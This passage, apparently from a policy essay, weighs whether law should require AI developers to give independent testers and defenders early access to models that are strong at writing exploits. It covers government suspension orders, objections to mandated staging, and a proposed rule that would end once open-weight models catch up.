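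A law could also protect developers from sudden orders. The June ban showed that the US government can stop a release without a licensing system. Because no statute covers AI releases, it acts through private letters under a law written for other purposes. A statute could require written reasons, set a deadline for the government to justify a suspension and give the developer a right of appeal.

Supporters of voluntary staging can reply that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. Estimates of the best head start range from a few weeks to about six months, and a law that set the period now could be out of date within a year. Developers also know their models best, and can change their plans in a day when a rival releases something similar. These are good reasons not to fix the length of a head start by law, but weaker reasons to let each company decide whether to take part, because the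 companies that stay out may be the ones that most need the review.

Others want the government neither to require staged access nor to ask for it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argues in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access to America's best models undercuts the country's strategy for winning the AI race. The argument based on defenders' needs is more convincing. Government-approved lists leave out most of the organisations that need protection, and they don't stop anyone from using a Chinese open-weight model. But this argument is strongest once an open-weight model has caught up with the restricted ones, and none had when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

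A law could apply only to models that are clearly better at writing exploits than anything the public can already use. It would require developers to give independent testers and a broad group of defenders access before public release. The requirement would end automatically when an open-weight model matched the new model's results on the same tests. Regulators would need good public measurements of the gap between new models and those already available, and AISI's are the closest to this that any government has produced.
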